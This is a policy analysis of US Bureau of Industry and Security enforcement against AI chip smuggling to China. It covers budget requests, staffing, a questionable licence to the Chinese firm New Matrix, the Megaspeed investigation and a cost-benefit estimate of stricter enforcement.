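The price of smuggled chips in China would be a better guide if someone tracked it consistently. One broker on Epoch AI's list allegedly resold $180 million of chips for $230 million, a markup of 28%, and another roughly doubled his money. A rising markup would suggest that smuggling had become harder, although prices also depend on demand and lawful supply. Repeating the same random check of exported chips every year would avoid these problems.

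### BIS's budget and staff

BIS has a total budget of $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. In testimony to Congress on 14 July, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, explained what this would mean for enforcement:

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
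| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the new positions include 290 agents, and that BIS also wants 38 specialised engineers who could classify products and testify in court.

These resources are small for the job. The United States exports about $2 trillion of goods a year, or nearly $7 billion for every enforcement position. Most of those goods need no licence, but BIS has to find the ones that do, and it also has to police foreign-made goods that never enter the United States. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth about 20 times the annual enforcement budget.

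In recent years BIS has made more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, covering machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else it controls. If each official abroad made 40 visits a year, the current 25 would make 1,000 and a staff of 65 would make 2,600. The larger number would be enough to sample large data centres regularly, but not to visit every buyer.

Kessler said that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The request would only slightly more than double its size, and Congress may give less. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and received about three-quarters of that. The number of officials abroad has still risen from 12 to 25 since June 2025.

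According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That is possible, since one settlement with Applied Materials brought in $252 million. But fines are a poor way to judge the agents, because catching a front company with no assets earns the government very little, and a visit that prevents a diversion earns nothing.

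More money alone would not solve all of BIS's problems. *Export Controls*, a June 2025 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs and had last attempted an agency-wide one in 2016. About 9% of its positions were vacant at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Since 2013, the enforcement side had grown from 171 positions to 247, but the licensing side had gained only one, despite years of new controls on Russia and China.

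GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) also reports that BIS keeps information about licence applications in several classified and unclassified systems, and that the Defense, Energy and State Departments, which help review applications, cannot easily see all of it. Officials from those departments said BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without asking them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to give the other departments full access to the information.

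Better systems matter more now that BIS collects quarterly reports from foundries, monthly reports on sales to American companies abroad, and licence applications from five more countries. An analyst who could search all of these at once might notice a broker from a refused application reappearing in another company's order. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) supported the budget request in a letter that called technical modernisation at BIS long overdue.

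### A licence for a company in an empty building

BIS tells foundries to treat an invalid address as a red flag, but in November 2026 reporters found that it had apparently missed one. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of a *New York Times* report, describes a visit to the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had cleared to build Nvidia's H200s into servers. The address was an unfinished shell in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, with wires hanging in place of lights, and the building's directory did not list the company.

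New Matrix was 17 months old and had little online presence. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) reports that Chinese company records link its owner to a private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but no government has confirmed this. The *Times* had raised questions in September about another approved company, Maginfra.

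An empty registered office does not prove fraud, because Chinese companies often register at one address and work at another, and New Matrix may have a real factory elsewhere. But BIS's January 2026 policy requires a buyer to explain how it screens customers and guards its site, so BIS should know where that factory is. The uncertainty about its location is more serious because New Matrix assembles servers, and companies that do so normally pass them on to someone else.

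BIS would have had some difficulty making the same visit, because China's commerce ministry arranges official checks. But BIS could still have asked for electricity bills, photographs or a video tour, or looked up the owners in the company register, as the reporters did. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the *Times* she had "a ton of concerns" about whether either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough checking.

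Commerce's public defence has been general. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that on 20 November a BIS spokesperson pointed to the "significant additional national security-related requirements" in the January policy. The statement describes the rules for applicants but does not explain how New Matrix met them.

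BIS approved only about 26% of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell to Chinese buyers. However, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that Nvidia's requests relied partly on possible smuggling fronts. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that approved buyers also included companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though some were added to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

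Staff may also have been under pressure to hurry. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year. Both accounts can be true if the applications waited for months and then moved quickly.

The government also has a financial interest in approving sales. According to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the H200s come from Taiwan to the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25% tariff on them before they go on to China. The two Democrats call this an unconstitutional export tax. At $30,000 a chip, the tariff on all 879,868 approved chips would come to about $6.6 billion, more than 50 times BIS's enforcement budget.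 Few of the chips have shipped, but the arrangement is awkward because the government is also supposed to refuse risky buyers.

### Trade talks, Megaspeed and the claim of record penalties

Current and former officials told The Wire China that Commerce had put trade negotiations ahead of export controls. The clearest public example is the suspension of the Affiliates Rule under the trade truce with China. But the same officials said licence approvals had stalled, leaving tens of thousands of applications pending. The delays also kept chips and tools from Chinese companies, so the controls were not consistently looser in practice.

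The Megaspeed case raises the most serious questions about interference. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that Commerce had reportedly suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) also accuses Commerce of resisting months of warnings from the Treasury, State and Defense Departments. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons say the inquiry reportedly changed after it moved to the Justice Department. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, amid reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

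According to Commerce and Justice, Justice simply took the lead in a criminal investigation. The charges against Shuwei Shao in December show that prosecutors did not drop it, but something may still have delayed it. Democrats have complained, and so has Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in November that he was frustrated by how long Commerce had taken to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Broadband Breakfast reports.

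Diplomatic concerns do not always take priority over export controls. BIS issued its November rule on remote access in the same week as President Trump's trip to Asia for a summit in China. However, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, so the rule is not strong evidence that Commerce itself had become stricter.

The administration's main answer to these criticisms is its record on penalties. Kessler told Congress that BIS's total penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which is evidently the source of the "eighteen-fold increase" the two departments later advertised. A comparison with 2023 would show much less growth, because Seagate's penalty alone that year was almost as large as the 2025 total. Kessler also said that administrative penalties had already doubled again in 2026, which is a real increase. But the three settlements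 he cited concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and sensors, not smuggled AI processors. For smuggled processors, he pointed to the Super Micro indictment.

### Is stricter enforcement worth the cost?

Sceptics argue that BIS cannot keep up with smugglers. A smuggler can set up a new company in days, while BIS took about two years from opening its Megaspeed inquiry to putting the company on the Entity List. Meanwhile, lawful sellers wait for licences. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, an August 2026 article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a survey of American companies whose products were stuck in licence reviews. Of these companies, 82% said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order.

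That figure is a good argument for faster licensing of ordinary goods, but a weak one against controlling AI chips, because the article covers many kinds of products, most of them already available in China. No Chinese company can supply processors as good as Nvidia's in similar numbers, and American rules also bind the foreign foundries that could make them.

A more difficult objection is that successful enforcement would help Huawei. Every smuggled Nvidia chip takes a potential sale from a Chinese chipmaker, so stopping the smuggling would give Huawei more customers, revenue and feedback on its software. The Chinese government seems to see the benefit, since it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the United States allowed sales to resume.

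In the short term, though, Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity and memory, and more orders would not provide either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal before the 2022 controls. Enforcement probably speeds up that effort, but the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment slow it down, and so far the slowing effect looks larger.

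Supporters of enforcement can argue that it limits China's computing power even if some chips get through. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those markups, a Chinese company with a fixed budget gets a third to a half fewer chips, often without repairs or support. Smuggling in small lots also makes it harder to assemble the large, uniform clusters that the most advanced training needs. The Super Micro case weakens the argument about clusters, since prosecutors allege that more than $500 million of servers went to China within a few weeks.

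Smuggled chips make up a large share of China's AI computing power but a small share of the world's. The median estimate is about 3% of the global total at the end of 2025, roughly what the American developer xAI alone had. Some of the gap between China and the United States would exist without any controls, because American companies spend more on data centres. But Chinese companies would very likely have bought more chips if they could have ordered freely.

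The additional spending that BIS wants also looks modest beside the possible effect. If an extra $179 million a year prevented one-tenth of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, it would keep out 48,000 H100-equivalents:

$179 million ÷ 48,000 ≈ $3,700 each

That is a small fraction of a chip's price. The one-tenth is an assumption, and the true cost would be higher because some thwarted buyers would rent chips abroad instead. But even if the share were only 2%, the cost would be about $19,000, less than the price of an H100.

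Licensing could easily cancel out the benefit of preventing a tenth of the smuggling. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved about 880,000 H200-class chips for Chinese buyers, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Few of them arrived, partly because Beijing was also scrutinising the purchases, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). If both governments had let the sales go ahead, preventing a tenth of the smuggling would have made little difference to China's total supply. It would have mattered mainly for Blackwell chips, which BIS does not license for China, and for military buyers, who could not get a licence for any of these chips.
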